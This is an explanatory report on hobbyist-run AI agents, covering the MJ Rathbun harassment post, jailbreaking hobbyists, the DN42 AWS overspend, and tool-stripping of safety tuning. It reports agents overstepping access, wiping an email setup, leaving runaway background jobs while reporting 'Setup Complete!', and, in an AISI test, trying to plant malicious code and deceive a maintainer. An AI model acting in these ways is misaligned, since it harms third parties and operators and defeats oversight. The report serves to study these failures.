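Some readers think Shambaugh's 20% estimate is far too low. One of them, commenting on his blog as Évelyne, suggested that the operator had been playing Rathbun as a character. In her account, getting code into real scientific software made the role-play more absorbing. Shambaugh then rejected the character because it was an AI agent, which would hurt a person who identified with it, and she suggested that the operator retaliated through the character. She pointed to the difference in tone between the attack and the rest of the agent's blog, and said that in her experience Claude Opus loses track of much simpler characters unless someone steers it.

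The change of tone is a fair point, but a refusal could also have triggered it without the operator's help, since the persona file has a line for that situation. Her experience with Opus matters only if Rathbun was running on Opus at the time. A Hacker News commenter suspected that the operator was lying about how much they directed the agent, because its personality resembled the operator's. The two would also be alike if the operator had only written the persona file.

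404 Media wrote that it was impossible to tell from the information online whether Rathbun was an autonomous agent or a human pretending to be one. The operator's statement appeared later, but because it is anonymous, it does little to settle the question. Daniel Feenberg, commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), argued that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. He is right that autonomy has not been proved, but his claim that there is "no evidence" for it ignores the signs above.

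### What holds in every version

A volunteer who applied his project's rule became the subject of a researched, personal attack under his real name, while the agent's operator stayed anonymous. Whoever decided on the attack, the operator could have taken the post down but left it up. If the operator ordered the attack or wrote it by hand, they knew about the post from the start. If the agent acted alone, the operator still learned of the complaints from the agent's own messages and let it continue. The evidence that the operator was negligent after the attack is therefore stronger than the evidence that the agent acted on its own.

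Whether this was harm without malice depends on whether the operator ordered the post. If the agent acted alone, its operator was a hobbyist with a careless set-up. If the operator ordered the post, they wanted to hurt someone, at least that night, and the case is ordinary harassment. The mildness of the persona file would then matter much less, because the hostile instruction came separately. Shambaugh concludes that personalised harassment is now easy to produce, hard to trace and effective, and that the exact scenario doesn't matter. That last point may be true for the person attacked.

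The agent's full logs could settle most of this, because they would contain every message from the operator with its time, the model in use when the agent wrote the post, and each edit to the persona file. Shambaugh asked for the file's history, but the operator published only one version. The operator could also edit any logs before releasing them, so the model providers' records would be the best check. The company whose model wrote the post presumably received any instructions given just before it, but may have no record of how the persona file developed, because the operator had spread the work over several providers.

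## Who runs these experiments, and why?

The operators of Rathbun and ChaosGPT are anonymous, so little is known for certain about their motives. The most useful research covers a related hobby, getting chatbots to say things their makers don't want them to say.

### People who break chatbots for fun

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who jailbreak language models. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. The researchers began with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one who else to talk to. They recorded almost 27 hours of video and asked participants to demonstrate an attack live. They labelled more than 2,000 passages with 265 tags, grouped the tags into 16 categories, and used these to explain what people were doing and why. This method, called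 grounded theory, suits a hobby that didn't yet have an agreed name. It doesn't measure how common a view is, and the researchers mostly avoid giving numbers.

"Summon a Demon and Bind It", an interview study of people who try to make language models misbehave, describes the activity as a non-malicious search for a model's limits. People do it by hand, borrow freely from each other, and often don't know why a trick works. Most of those interviewed did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. One said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Another described a "trance state of trial and error" that could take up an hour or two he had not meant to spend. Many were also worried about AI, including one who wanted the public to see how quickly a clever opponent could break the models' safeguards. Others liked the attention. One participant's tweet, in which ChatGPT rewrote the rap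 song "Baby Got Back" in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*, reached about 100,000 people.

The finding that these people meant no harm rests on their own accounts, and Inie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess to a crime. The study's design also partly produced this finding, because it recruited people who shared their jailbreaks openly and included openness in its definition of the activity. It would have left out anyone who attacked models secretly for profit. Many participants were professionals who worked for employers including Microsoft, Google and several universities, though one did inventory at a weed farm. Twenty-four of the 28 participants were men. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and only four agreed to an interview.

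Some ordinary chatbot users also jailbreak for fun. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) reports a survey of about 900 chatbot users. Of these, 13.4% had jailbroken a chatbot for entertainment, 14.2% to explore its limits and 13.2% to get information it had refused to give. Respondents could give more than one reason. About 19% of the men and 5.5% of the women had done it for entertainment.

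These people were using chatbots, so we can learn only a limited amount about agents from their motives. One of Inie's interviewees said of a rude reply in a private chat, "you're the only person who sees it, who cares, right?" He thought the trouble started when an attack affected someone else, as when people tricked social media bots into insulting others. An agent on the open internet can affect other people from the start. The interviewees usually spent between fifteen minutes and an afternoon on an attack. They typed every prompt themselves, so the attack ended when they got bored, whereas an agent on a schedule keeps running after its operator loses interest.

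### The Morris worm, 1988

People were releasing programs to see what would happen long before AI agents existed. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It got in through flaws in common Unix software, including a mail program, and by guessing weak passwords. According to the security company Radware, the worm checked each machine for an existing copy of itself, but one time in seven it infected the machine again even if it found one. The worm kept returning to the same machines, and one that it reached 70 times would have picked up about ten extra copies, all competing for the same processor.

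The Morris worm slowed computers to a halt. Purdue cyberTAP's *Do you know what the Morris worm is?* (2024) estimates that it affected about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet within 24 hours. The true number is uncertain, and PC Gamer's *Remembering the Morris Worm, the first internet felony* says only that it was between hundreds and thousands.

Morris's reasons are uncertain too. A friend told a reporter that the worm was a harmless experiment that had spread because of a programming error, according to *The Morris Worm*. Morris said he had wanted to measure the size of the internet. At his trial, he said he had wanted to show how poor computer security was, according to History of Information. IFLScience quotes Cornell's 1989 report, which mentions speculation about revenge, curiosity and a desire to impress someone. Critics asked why he had released the worm from MIT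 instead of Cornell. His motive is still disputed after a criminal trial, so an anonymous operator's blog post is unlikely to settle why that operator ran an experiment.

When Morris realised what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard tried to warn other researchers with an anonymous post, but it was too late. The attempt suggests that he hadn't wanted the damage, although posting anonymously also protected him. By then his worm was running on thousands of other people's machines and he had no way to turn it off, whereas Rathbun's operator could have stopped the agent at any time.

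### Young people who hack for the challenge

Research on young hackers gives some idea of how play can lead to harm. For *Pathways Into Cyber Crime* (2017), the UK's National Crime Agency interviewed offenders and people on the fringes of crime. According to a summary by Professional Security, they were motivated mainly by the satisfaction of completing a challenge and by their reputation among peers, and money was not necessarily a priority. The average suspect in the agency's cybercrime cases in 2015 was 17 years old, compared with 37 in its drugs cases. The BBC's *Free hacking tools 'help young into cyber-crime'* reported that many had started on websites about cheating at games or modifying them. The agency warned that its report relied on a small number of interviews.

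The National Crime Agency's *Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime in the UK* (2022) found much the same motives five years later. It describes a common route that begins when an opponent uses a paid service to flood a young gamer's connection with traffic, knocking them offline. The gamer finds out how it was done, tries the service, and then uses it on others for revenge or to win. Some gamers don't know this is a crime. Curiosity helps them progress, but the agency thought belonging and "kudos" within a group were likely the key motives for more serious offending.

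Most of them stop after contact with the police or after leaving the group. Of 67 young people involved in such attacks, eight went on to more serious computer crime. The National Crime Agency's later evaluation, *Cyber Prevent* (2026), found that only six of 1,041 people referred to its outreach programme had a proven computer-misuse offence afterwards. The evaluation would have missed offences that the police never detected or proved, and the agency does not claim that the programme caused the low rate.

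Schools see the same behaviour on a smaller scale. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), examined 215 data breaches that insiders caused in education between January 2022 and August 2024. Students were responsible for 57% of them, according to the ICO's *Insider threat of students leading to increasing number of cyber attacks* (2025). In one case, three Year 11 pupils (aged 15 or 16) broke into a system with personal information on more than 1,400 students and said they had wanted to test their skills. The ICO also lists dares, notoriety, money, revenge and rivalries as reasons why children hack. In almost a third of the breaches, students guessed a weak password or found one written down, and only 5% involved sophisticated techniques.

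In November 2025 a 15-year-old in Japan found a flaw in Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service, by studying its network traffic. Police say he used ChatGPT to write a program that cancelled 46,812 customers' accounts in under four hours. He admitted it and said he had no grudge against the company, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service*. He told police that he enjoyed analysing network communications, according to Antoniuk's *Japanese teen arrested over cyberattack that disrupted anime streaming service*. The company said it had to suspend the service for more than a month.

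Earlier that year, a 17-year-old from Osaka had taken about 7.25 million membership records from a chain of internet cafes, again using a program he had made with ChatGPT. He told investigators that finding vulnerabilities was fun, according to Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025). Police have not confirmed any misuse of the records, but they had also arrested him on suspicion of buying Pokémon cards with someone else's credit card, so curiosity may not have been his only motive. The program had circulated in a group chat, and authorities suspect that others joined in, including a boy then in sixth grade, according to Jiji Press' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator*.

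The Japan Times (2025) reported a third Japanese case, in which three boys aged 14 to 16 had used ChatGPT in a program that fraudulently took out mobile phone subscriptions. One said he wanted to attract attention on social media with a sophisticated scheme. The boys had also sold about 2,500 subscriptions for some ¥7.5 million in cryptocurrency.

As far as the reports show, none of these boys was running an agent. They ran programs that ChatGPT had helped write. They also knew they were getting into systems without permission, which most hobbyist experimenters do not set out to do. Their stated motives come from police accounts, and an arrested teenager has good reason to say he did it just for fun. Even so, the Bandai case is hard to explain by money or revenge, and it shows that a person can do a lot of damage to strangers without seeming to want anything from them.

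### What "for the lols" covers

Someone who says they ran an unrestricted agent "for the lols" may have done it out of curiosity, for amusement, to get views, to make a point about AI, because they believe AI should be free, or to make money. These motives matter most once the agent has hurt someone and the operator has to decide whether to stop it. Few operators have explained that decision, so much of what follows is inference.

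Curiosity can lead an operator to let harm continue or to limit it. Someone who wants to know what an agent will do may find it most interesting when it misbehaves. Shambaugh guesses that Rathbun's operator was "too interested in seeing their social experiment play out to pull the plug". The boy in the Bandai case carried on after the company blocked him, changing his internet address about 30 times. Morris, however, tried to limit the damage. If he really wanted to measure the internet, he had a question that could be answered. An operator who wants to see what an agent will do next never gets a final answer, and so always has a reason to leave it running.

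Amusement probably fades faster. An operator who enjoys an agent's odd behaviour may stop it when it hurts someone, or lose interest and leave it running. An operator who finds the victim's distress funny wants the harm, and so is no longer a hobbyist experimenter in the sense used here.

Status is a more worrying motive, because harm can bring a bigger audience. The boy who attacked the internet cafes announced it in advance and reported his success live on social media. One of Inie's interviewees, a former improvisational comedian, said that publishing the results and answering the people who responded was part of the play. Nobody in that study described hurting people for views, but an operator who wants a reaction has less reason to stop when strangers get angry. The audience could also give the operator a reason to stop, if the people whose approval they want are disgusted.

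An operator who wants to show that AI is dangerous has little reason to continue once the agent has done something dangerous, and strong reason to tell people about it, so they should be fairly easy to stop. But a closed test can usually make the same point, so releasing the agent among strangers suggests that the operator also wanted a spectacle. "I was exposing a problem" is also a convenient excuse afterwards, as Morris's changing explanations illustrate.

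There is little evidence that ideology motivates these operators. Shambaugh lists ideology among the reasons Rathbun's operator might have pretended that the agent was acting alone. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog wrote that AI needs the same rights as humans and wouldn't have said anything bad if it had been treated more nicely, though another reader took this as a joke. Anyone who seriously believed this might see a complaint about their agent as prejudice and keep the agent running on principle. Such beliefs are more likely among the people who produce uncensored models than among the operators in these cases.

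The most obvious reason for an operator to continue is money. An operator who owned a cryptocurrency tied to the agent, like the coins that Truth Terminal and Rathbun inspired, could lose money by switching the agent off or apologising. There is no good evidence that this happened in either case.

The same person can have several of these motives and can acquire new ones as the experiment goes on. Someone may start an agent out of curiosity, then discover that they like the attention when it goes viral. The reasons an operator gives at the start are therefore a poor guide to whether they will stop.

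### How many people do this?

Nobody has a reliable count of the people running these experiments. BestHub's *When No One Orders It* reports that OpenClaw had over 217,000 stars on GitHub within weeks, but stars are only bookmarks, so that number can include people who never installed the program and leave out some who did.

Even an exact count of installations would mostly count ordinary users. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) analysed what OpenClaw users wrote online about their agents. Among 11,754 posts about the results of letting an agent work by itself, 45% concerned how well it did the task and 24% concerned the time it saved. These are the concerns of people who want their errands done. Users were also giving their agents more and more access, and one was "working on getting mine a phone number, and access to a debit card". An agent with unusual powers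 may therefore belong to an ordinary user.

The closest count of these hobbyists comes from Wiz, which found roughly 17,000 human owners behind Moltbook's agents. Sending an agent to a forum for bots had little practical use, so many of these owners were probably there to see what would happen, though some were surely promoting cryptocurrencies or running simple scripts. The figure leaves out everyone who never joined Moltbook, including people whose agents run on local models and leave no record with any company. Even so, at least thousands of people have probably tried an experiment of this kind.

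Surveys of related behaviour give much larger numbers, but the behaviour they measure is easier. The National Crime Agency found that 20% of children aged 10 to 16 had done things that break the UK's computer-misuse law, and 25% of those who play games had. A child can do that by logging into a friend's account. About one in seven people in the jailbreaking survey had tested a chatbot's limits, which takes a few minutes of typing. Setting up an agent takes more work and often costs money, so probably far fewer people try it.

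## How does the software around a model turn a loose goal into harm?

An operator may mean well, but the agent has only their instructions to work from. If these are vague, the model fills the gaps, and the scaffold carries out whatever the model chooses, sometimes many times. A May 2026 case, in which an agent ran up a large bill while trying to catalogue a hobbyists' computer network, shows several steps in this process.

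### The DN42 scan

DN42 is a private network where volunteers practise running the technology behind the internet's main routes. On 9 May an account called JertLinc3522 posted a message on the site where members register. It said it was "a friendly AI agent" whose user wanted it to join "in order to create an index of the network", and asked an administrator to set up its registration. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces the message. The agent's deadline was the following week, when its operator's key to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers, would expire.

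The message gives the goal in the agent's words, which are vague. An index could be a list of the registered networks, and one member asked whether existing tools already provided that. It could also be a record of every machine that answers, which requires a port scan, in which a program probes each address to see which services respond. The software news site InfoQ describes the job as a port scan in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026). Such scans are fairly common on DN42 and many members don't mind them, so the goal was not outrageous. But as the agent reported it, the goal had a deadline and no limit on speed, equipment or cost.

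The agent planned to scan "at 20 Gbps with redundancy and fail-over capacity", or 20 billion bits a second with spare machines in case of failure. It decided this required five large AWS servers, each with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5 Gbps connection, plus load balancers to distribute the traffic. Any one of the five had enough bandwidth for the planned scan. The community estimated that one small $5-a-month server could have done the whole job.

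The agent ordered its machines by submitting a template, a file that lists everything AWS should build. It then submitted the same template repeatedly, and AWS built duplicate sets. The operator shut the agent down after about 24 hours, according to Lan Tian. InfoQ reports that the operator noticed the problem only when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. The members may have caused some of the cost, because Lan Tian's account has sections on "gaslighting" the agent and on wasting its outgoing traffic, for which AWS charges.

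The agent told the members that its instructions barred it from writing code in shared repositories without permission. This restriction kept it from filling in a harmless registration form, but its AWS key gave it unrestricted rights to rent machines. The operator bore most of the damage, but volunteers also spent time on the agent before banning it and deciding that only real people could take part. The operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed".

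### How the model chooses the means

A better agent might well have picked a smaller server. But most requests leave out nearly everything a person would take for granted, such as "don't spend thousands of dollars on this". The model has to infer those limits, and it may infer them badly if the obvious method isn't available.

In a two-week trial, Shapira and colleagues put their agents on a private chat server and invited researchers to try to break them. One researcher, who did not own the agent Ash, told it a secret by email and asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email. When she kept pressing, it offered to reset the whole email account, asked her twice for confirmation and wiped its mail set-up. The message was still on the mail provider's website, and Ash's owner had to reinstall everything.

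Her secret was a password, and Ash could have suggested that she change it. The model is only partly at fault for Ash's drastic choice, because she had approved it, but the email that stopped working belonged to someone else.

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such failures systematically, starting from 66 harmless tasks in OSWorld, a standard test for agents that operate a desktop computer. For each task, a language model suggested something that could plausibly go wrong and a small change in wording that would make it more likely. Other models checked that the request still sounded like a real user's and did not ask for the harm. This produced 361 starting points. An agent then carried out each request, and if nothing bad happened, the software revised the wording and tried again, up to ten times.

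In one example, the user wanted a restricted account for remote login, but the agent turned on password logins for every account on the machine, which made the whole system easier to attack. When users made vague requests to clean up files, agents deleted too much. Across the clusters of failures, agents did not reliably preserve data, limit changes to the relevant part of the system, or use the least access the task required unless the request told them to.

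Claude Haiku 4.5 caused harm from up to 72.5% of the starting points for operating-system tasks and up to 60.8% of those for tasks involving several applications. OpenAI's Operator agent reached 81.6% and 67.8%. Jones and colleagues tested the more capable Claude Opus 4.5 on a smaller sample because of its cost, and it reached about 85% on both. The automatic grader rated the harm high or critical for roughly 10% of the starting points for Haiku and 15% for Opus.

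These figures show how often a persistent search for bad wording succeeds, not how often ordinary requests end in harm. For Haiku and Operator, the researchers kept only tasks that had caused no harm in five runs with the original wording. Human checkers confirmed only 79.5% of the cases they reviewed, so the grader also overcounted harm. But other agents shared the weakness. When the researchers tried 117 human-confirmed wordings on seven other agents, three times each, between 35% and 54% of the wordings caused harm at least once, depending on the agent.

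A hobbyist who types one request probably has a small chance of stumbling on such wording. An agent that runs for weeks takes on many more tasks, some of which it sets itself, so a rare failure has more chances to occur. The scaffold's features largely determine how far that failure spreads.

### Loops, schedules and retries

Some tasks never give the model a reason to end its loop. Shapira and colleagues became interested in this by accident, when an owner saw two agents replying to each other in what looked like an endless loop, panicked and took one of them down. A person had actually been prompting the agents every few messages. The researchers then tried four ways to produce a real endless loop.

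When Ash was asked to watch its files until nothing changed, it checked for about three minutes and sensibly stopped. Another request, to keep updating a file and also check that the file was fresh, led Ash to write two background programs with no end condition and report "Setup Complete!" The programs kept running on the owner's server after the conversation ended. When someone asked, Ash could list the problems that ten such programs would cause, but it didn't stop the two it had already started.

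In a third attempt, two agents compared notes and stopped after a few minutes. Finally, a researcher told the same pair to answer each other's messages with a thought and a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the chunks of text by which companies bill for models. That is about the length of a short novel, so little money was wasted. More worryingly, the agents had started designing a system for coordinating with each other, which nobody had asked for.

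Scheduled wake-ups can restart an agent after its loop has ended. On each wake-up, OpenClaw tells the model to follow a checklist in a text file, which the agent can add to. If the model finds nothing to do, it returns a standard reply that the scaffold hides from the operator. Otherwise, it may answer an email or run a program without asking first. The agent may therefore have acted even if the operator hasn't heard from it.

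During the nine-day conversation, one of the agents scheduled a job to check indefinitely for the other's messages. MJ Rathbun's operator also told it to schedule its own work. But schedules don't make every agent independent. The agents in the trial stayed passive even after an update repaired some of the scheduling software.

Companies can lose track of an agent's work too. Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million on a failed Claude coding project and did not notice for nearly five months, according to *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026). Amazon has far more people to watch its spending than a hobbyist does, so inexperience is not the only reason such bills go unnoticed.

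Retries can cause harm when an action isn't safe to repeat. Reading a file twice changes nothing, but if an agent orders the same servers twice, its operator pays for both sets. A cautious programmer would check what the first order had produced before placing another. The DN42 agent resubmitted its template and multiplied the original mistake, much as the Morris worm kept reinfecting machines it had already reached.

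The bill was also slow to arrive. InfoQ reports that AWS's cost data can lag by up to 24 hours, and its budget alerts rely on the same data. AWS's activity log records a new server within minutes, but someone must have set up an alert on that log. A person renting servers by hand would need days to make a mistake that an agent can make in an afternoon, so a one-day delay matters much more with an agent.

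### Memory and persona files

A chatbot's mistake usually disappears with the conversation, but an agent with lasting memory may save the mistake to a file and read it again the next day. Other people can also influence what goes into that file.

A researcher asked two of the agents in *Agents of Chaos* to remember all their conversations with her. Each started a file about her that grew with every exchange. She also sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, until the mail server stopped working. Neither agent had warned its owner about the storage it was using.

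People could also get an agent to erase its memory. After Ash published a post naming six researchers without their consent, one of them told it that he was extremely upset. Ash offered to remove his name, but he rejected every offer as inadequate. Ash then deleted all the researchers' names from its memory files, agreed to leave the chat server and stopped answering other users. It refused to delete its entire main memory file. The episode ended when the owner told Ash that this was its server and it could stay. Ash had done something wrong, but in trying to make up for it, Ash stopped helping people who had no part in the dispute.

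Because an agent can also rewrite its persona file, it could become more aggressive without its operator noticing. The main evidence that this has led to harm in a hobbyist's experiment is an unconfirmed suggestion from Rathbun's operator. There is much better evidence that strangers can change what an agent remembers, because the researchers recorded the conversations and could inspect the files.

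### Sub-agents

Many scaffolds let an agent start other agents to do part of the work. The main agent writes the instructions for these sub-agents, so they may omit a limit that the operator set. Each sub-agent also runs its own loop, which gives the operator more activity to follow.

The DN42 agent started a sub-agent to join the members' chat channel. Lan Tian also describes the agent building a website with notes on how people in the channel behaved. The website had no obvious use for indexing a network, and the people it described had only been discussing what to do about the agent, which they had not invited.

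Agents can also mistake their own messages for another agent's. In the third of the looping experiments, an agent called Flux saw its own chat messages, thought a second copy of itself had written them, and began publicly posting its source code so that the two could compare. The other agent, Ash, worked out what was wrong but didn't step in, and Flux sorted out the confusion after about six minutes. Flux and Ash were equals, but a main agent and its sub-agents could make the same mistake if they shared an account.

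More agents do not always mean more harm, since a sub-agent may refuse its instructions, as ChaosGPT's did.

### Credentials and public channels

An agent needs passwords or keys to use an account, and these usually allow it to do everything the account can do, not just the job the operator had in mind. The DN42 operator wanted an index, but the key also allowed the agent to order an expensive set of servers.

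Strangers can also use an agent's access by talking to it. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents obeyed most requests from people who didn't own them, if the requests looked harmless. One researcher claimed that time was short and got the agent Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused to give out the social security number in an email, but when someone asked for the whole email, it forwarded it with the number included.

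An operator's good intentions offer no protection if a thief steals the credentials. InfoQ describes a three-person agency, with a normal AWS bill of $10 to $15 a month, that was charged $14,000 in one day after attackers took its access keys and used them to run Claude models. The agency had been experimenting with a chatbot that should have cost less than $100, but the keys gave access to every model on the service. The cause was theft rather than an agent's mistake, but as in the DN42 case, careless permissions allowed spending far beyond what the experiment needed.

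An agent with access to public channels can harm third parties directly. When a person reviews an agent's emails before they go out, they can discard an unpleasant draft before it reaches anyone else. AI Village's agents could send email without approval, so the first person to read an unpleasant message would be its recipient.

Ash's post naming the six researchers went to both the private chat server and Moltbook. Shapira and colleagues describe the post as autonomous. They also report that when Ash's owner asked it to summarise a day's events and post about them, it advertised that it was keeping someone's secret. A request to "post about your day" leaves the agent to decide whose names and secrets to include. Another agent then put Ash on a public list of "arrests", falsely accusing it of stealing the password.

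Much of *Agents of Chaos* is about people deliberately misleading agents. Most of its eleven case studies therefore show roughly what happens when a well-meaning operator puts an agent where strangers can reach it, rather than what a loose goal does by itself. The researchers were looking for examples of failure and did not estimate how often failures occur. They also describe five cases in which the agents resisted, including by refusing to fake the sender of an email and to tamper with data. OpenClaw was only a few months old at the time.

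### When an agent has a hard task and an open connection

The agents in that study were fairly passive, but newer models can be much more persistent when given a difficult goal. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered this in July 2026 while measuring how well agents solved a computer security challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran 122 attempts with seven models and later identified 19 actions it had not approved, all on the live internet and directed at real people and organisations.

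In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence that any of the actions caused real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

The 19 actions came from 10 of the 122 attempts, and most were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. Seventeen of the actions involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine of the 43 attempts with Mythos 5, or about a fifth, included at least one such action. These attempts were not all independent. The scaffold had no shared memory, but one agent left accounts and materials on the public internet that later agents found and used.

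AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. It had no system for monitoring the tests live. Errors in some prompts led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. AISI had also not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

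No hobbyist was involved, and the institute had asked the agents to break into simulated targets. Few hobbyists could reproduce the conditions, because the tested versions were not on public sale. But the institute meant no harm and knew far more about agents than a typical hobbyist does. It still left out an instruction that turned out to matter, and its general security monitoring took several days to catch the behaviour.

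### Are these ordinary software faults?

Arguably, none of this needs a special explanation. Programs have long got stuck in loops, repeated orders and run with too many permissions, and programmers know how to prevent these problems. InfoQ argues that controls available for years would have blocked both the DN42 order and the stolen-key spending. For example, an AWS customer can forbid an account from renting large machines. On this view, agents mostly need safer default settings, and their users need to learn precautions that programmers already know.

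The argument is convincing for DN42. The agent's plan was foolish, but it became expensive because a key had no limits and nobody was watching. A badly written script could have ordered duplicate servers just as easily, but somebody would have had to write it. The agent removed the effort that used to keep beginners from making expensive mistakes. A beginner renting five large servers by hand would have had to look up how to do it and would probably have seen the prices.

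It is less convincing for the failures that Jones and colleagues found. They excluded plain slips, such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save", and counted only cases in which the agent worked towards the harmful result because it had misjudged what the user wanted. They expect that greater capability alone will not solve this, and Opus did no better than the weaker Haiku, although the two samples were not identical. To tell a misjudgement from a slip, they relied partly on the agent's written reasoning, which they acknowledge may not reflect how the model reached its decision, and Operator showed no reasoning. The fault lies largely in the models, but their results give some reason to think it isn't permanent, because two openly available agents proved harder to lead astray than Operator and Claude Sonnet 4.5 while matching or beating them on ordinary tasks.

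Experts disagreed in much the same way about the institute's tests. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American in *AI agents went rogue again*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thought talk of AI "going rogue" could hide the human decisions behind the incident. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, blamed the lack of monitoring both there and in similar incidents at AI companies. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research studies deception by AI models, pointed out that agents from several developers had repeatedly taken routes their operators had not authorised. He said the developers still can't prevent this, despite having "multibillion-dollar incentives" to do so.

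Mitchell and Martin are right that people created the conditions. But the prompt errors do not fully explain the behaviour, because AISI found that it occurred in some attempts even when the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly. Better settings would have contained the behaviour but not removed the model's tendency to look for forbidden routes.

Default settings can also limit how many servers, dollars and hours an agent uses, but software can't easily detect that a blog post is unfair or an email unwelcome. A spending cap would not have stopped Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh, which cost almost nothing and used a blog and a GitHub account as their designers intended. Requiring a person to approve every public message might have stopped it, but only if the operator read the message and objected.

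Such a rule would also spoil many experiments. Safer defaults would probably help people who never change them the most, but hobbyist experimenters are among the operators most likely to change them.

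## Who strips safety tuning from open models, and what does that change?

Hobbyists can change the model as well as the software around it. Thousands of uncensored models are free to download, and anyone can put one in an agent. Most of the well-known experiments, however, ran on ordinary commercial models. The people who make uncensored models are a different group from the people who run stunt agents, though some of their reasons are similar.

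### Producers, copiers and application builders

The most detailed count comes from *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026). The firm's researchers searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, for words that usually mark an uncensored model. They found 17,727 candidate repositories (folders of files that users publish on the site) and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort them. For January 2024 to early March 2026, they counted 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies.

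The study calls the people who remove the safety tuning "producers". There were at least 1,055 of them, and 61% published only one model. Many of those people may have tried it once out of curiosity, but nobody asked them why. Just 22 accounts made 31% of the originals.

A newly altered model is often too big for a home computer. "Redistributors" compress it and convert it to formats that run on ordinary hardware. At least 1,011 accounts did this, including only 24% of the producers. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. One of the three takes requests from the public. Another belongs to a student in Cyprus who has converted more than 26,000 models of every kind, of which uncensored models are a small part.

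Each original has about 2.4 copies on average, and a model that others have copied stays available even if its producer deletes it. Other accounts made roughly 1,800 copies of the 192 originals from one producer, huihui-ai. Without those, the average falls to just under two, and some originals may have no copies.

Application builders write programs that use the models and publish these programs on GitHub. 10a Labs found 1,643 of them. Many rely on Ollama, which lets users download a model and run it on their own computers with a single command.

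Companies take part too. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned the creator of Dolphin, a popular family of uncensored models, to make one for it. The same volunteers who copy hobbyists' models then made 73 copies of that model.

### How automation raised output

Until late 2025, removing a model's refusals required some knowledge of how models work internally. Then the programmer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a free program that automates the process. Producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before its release. In the four and a half months afterwards, they published about 338 a month, and their number grew from roughly 640 to 1,055. One account used Heretic to alter models from 72 different families in 79 days.

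Heretic may not account for the whole increase. A little over half of the new models are attributed to it, which leaves about 150 a month that aren't, well above the old total of 89. Either other methods also became more popular, or some producers used Heretic without mentioning it. A fifth of the originals carry no sign of how they were made.

Builders were publishing about 30 applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth sped up in mid-2025, before Heretic existed, so a sudden glut of uncensored models cannot have started it. 10a Labs credits Ollama, which 43% of the applications mention in their documentation, but the evidence for this is mostly that the two grew at the same time.

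### How far to trust the counts

All of these figures depend on how accurately GPT-5 sorted the repositories. It went through them once, no person checked a sample of its decisions, and 10a Labs did not measure its error rate. GPT-5 rejected 30% of the keyword search results as irrelevant, and some irrelevant repositories may remain in the totals.

The search could find only models whose labels or makers indicated that safety tuning had been removed, and it did not cover private collections or rival sites such as China's ModelScope. The totals count repositories, so the same model can appear more than once.

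Other counts are similar. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) reports more than 6,500 in July with any of several labels for such models. The exact total is uncertain because the counts use different definitions and treat copies differently, but there are clearly thousands of these models and the number has grown quickly.

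It is much harder to say how many people use them, or for what, because the models mostly run on people's own computers.

### What "ambiguous" covers

10a Labs classed 411 (25%) of the 1,643 applications on GitHub as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous, meaning they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

The study reports no category for harmless applications, so the 75% it classed as ambiguous includes everything that was not openly malicious. That could include a program for writing crime novels, a tool for testing a company's own defences, and a chatbot whose author intended fraud but did not advertise it. The label describes what a program could do, not what its author intended, so the 75% is not a count of harmless hobby projects.

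The 25% figure may be too high. The study counts hacking, fraud and malware as malicious, but also "content that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include pornographic stories written for adults. It found 257 cybersecurity tools and 9 malware generators. Even if all of those were malicious, at least 145 of the 411 malicious applications were something else. Some were probably chatbots for criminals, but others may only have produced obscene content.

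10a Labs also says that the builders of the ambiguous applications left out safety limits on purpose. That is convincing for the general-purpose uncensored chatbots, which make up 37% of all the applications, but less so for the 16% that process documents. The count includes programs that only recommend an uncensored model. Dolphin, which powers 30% of the applications, leads mainly because it is available in Ollama by default, and some builders may have chosen it for its ease of installation.

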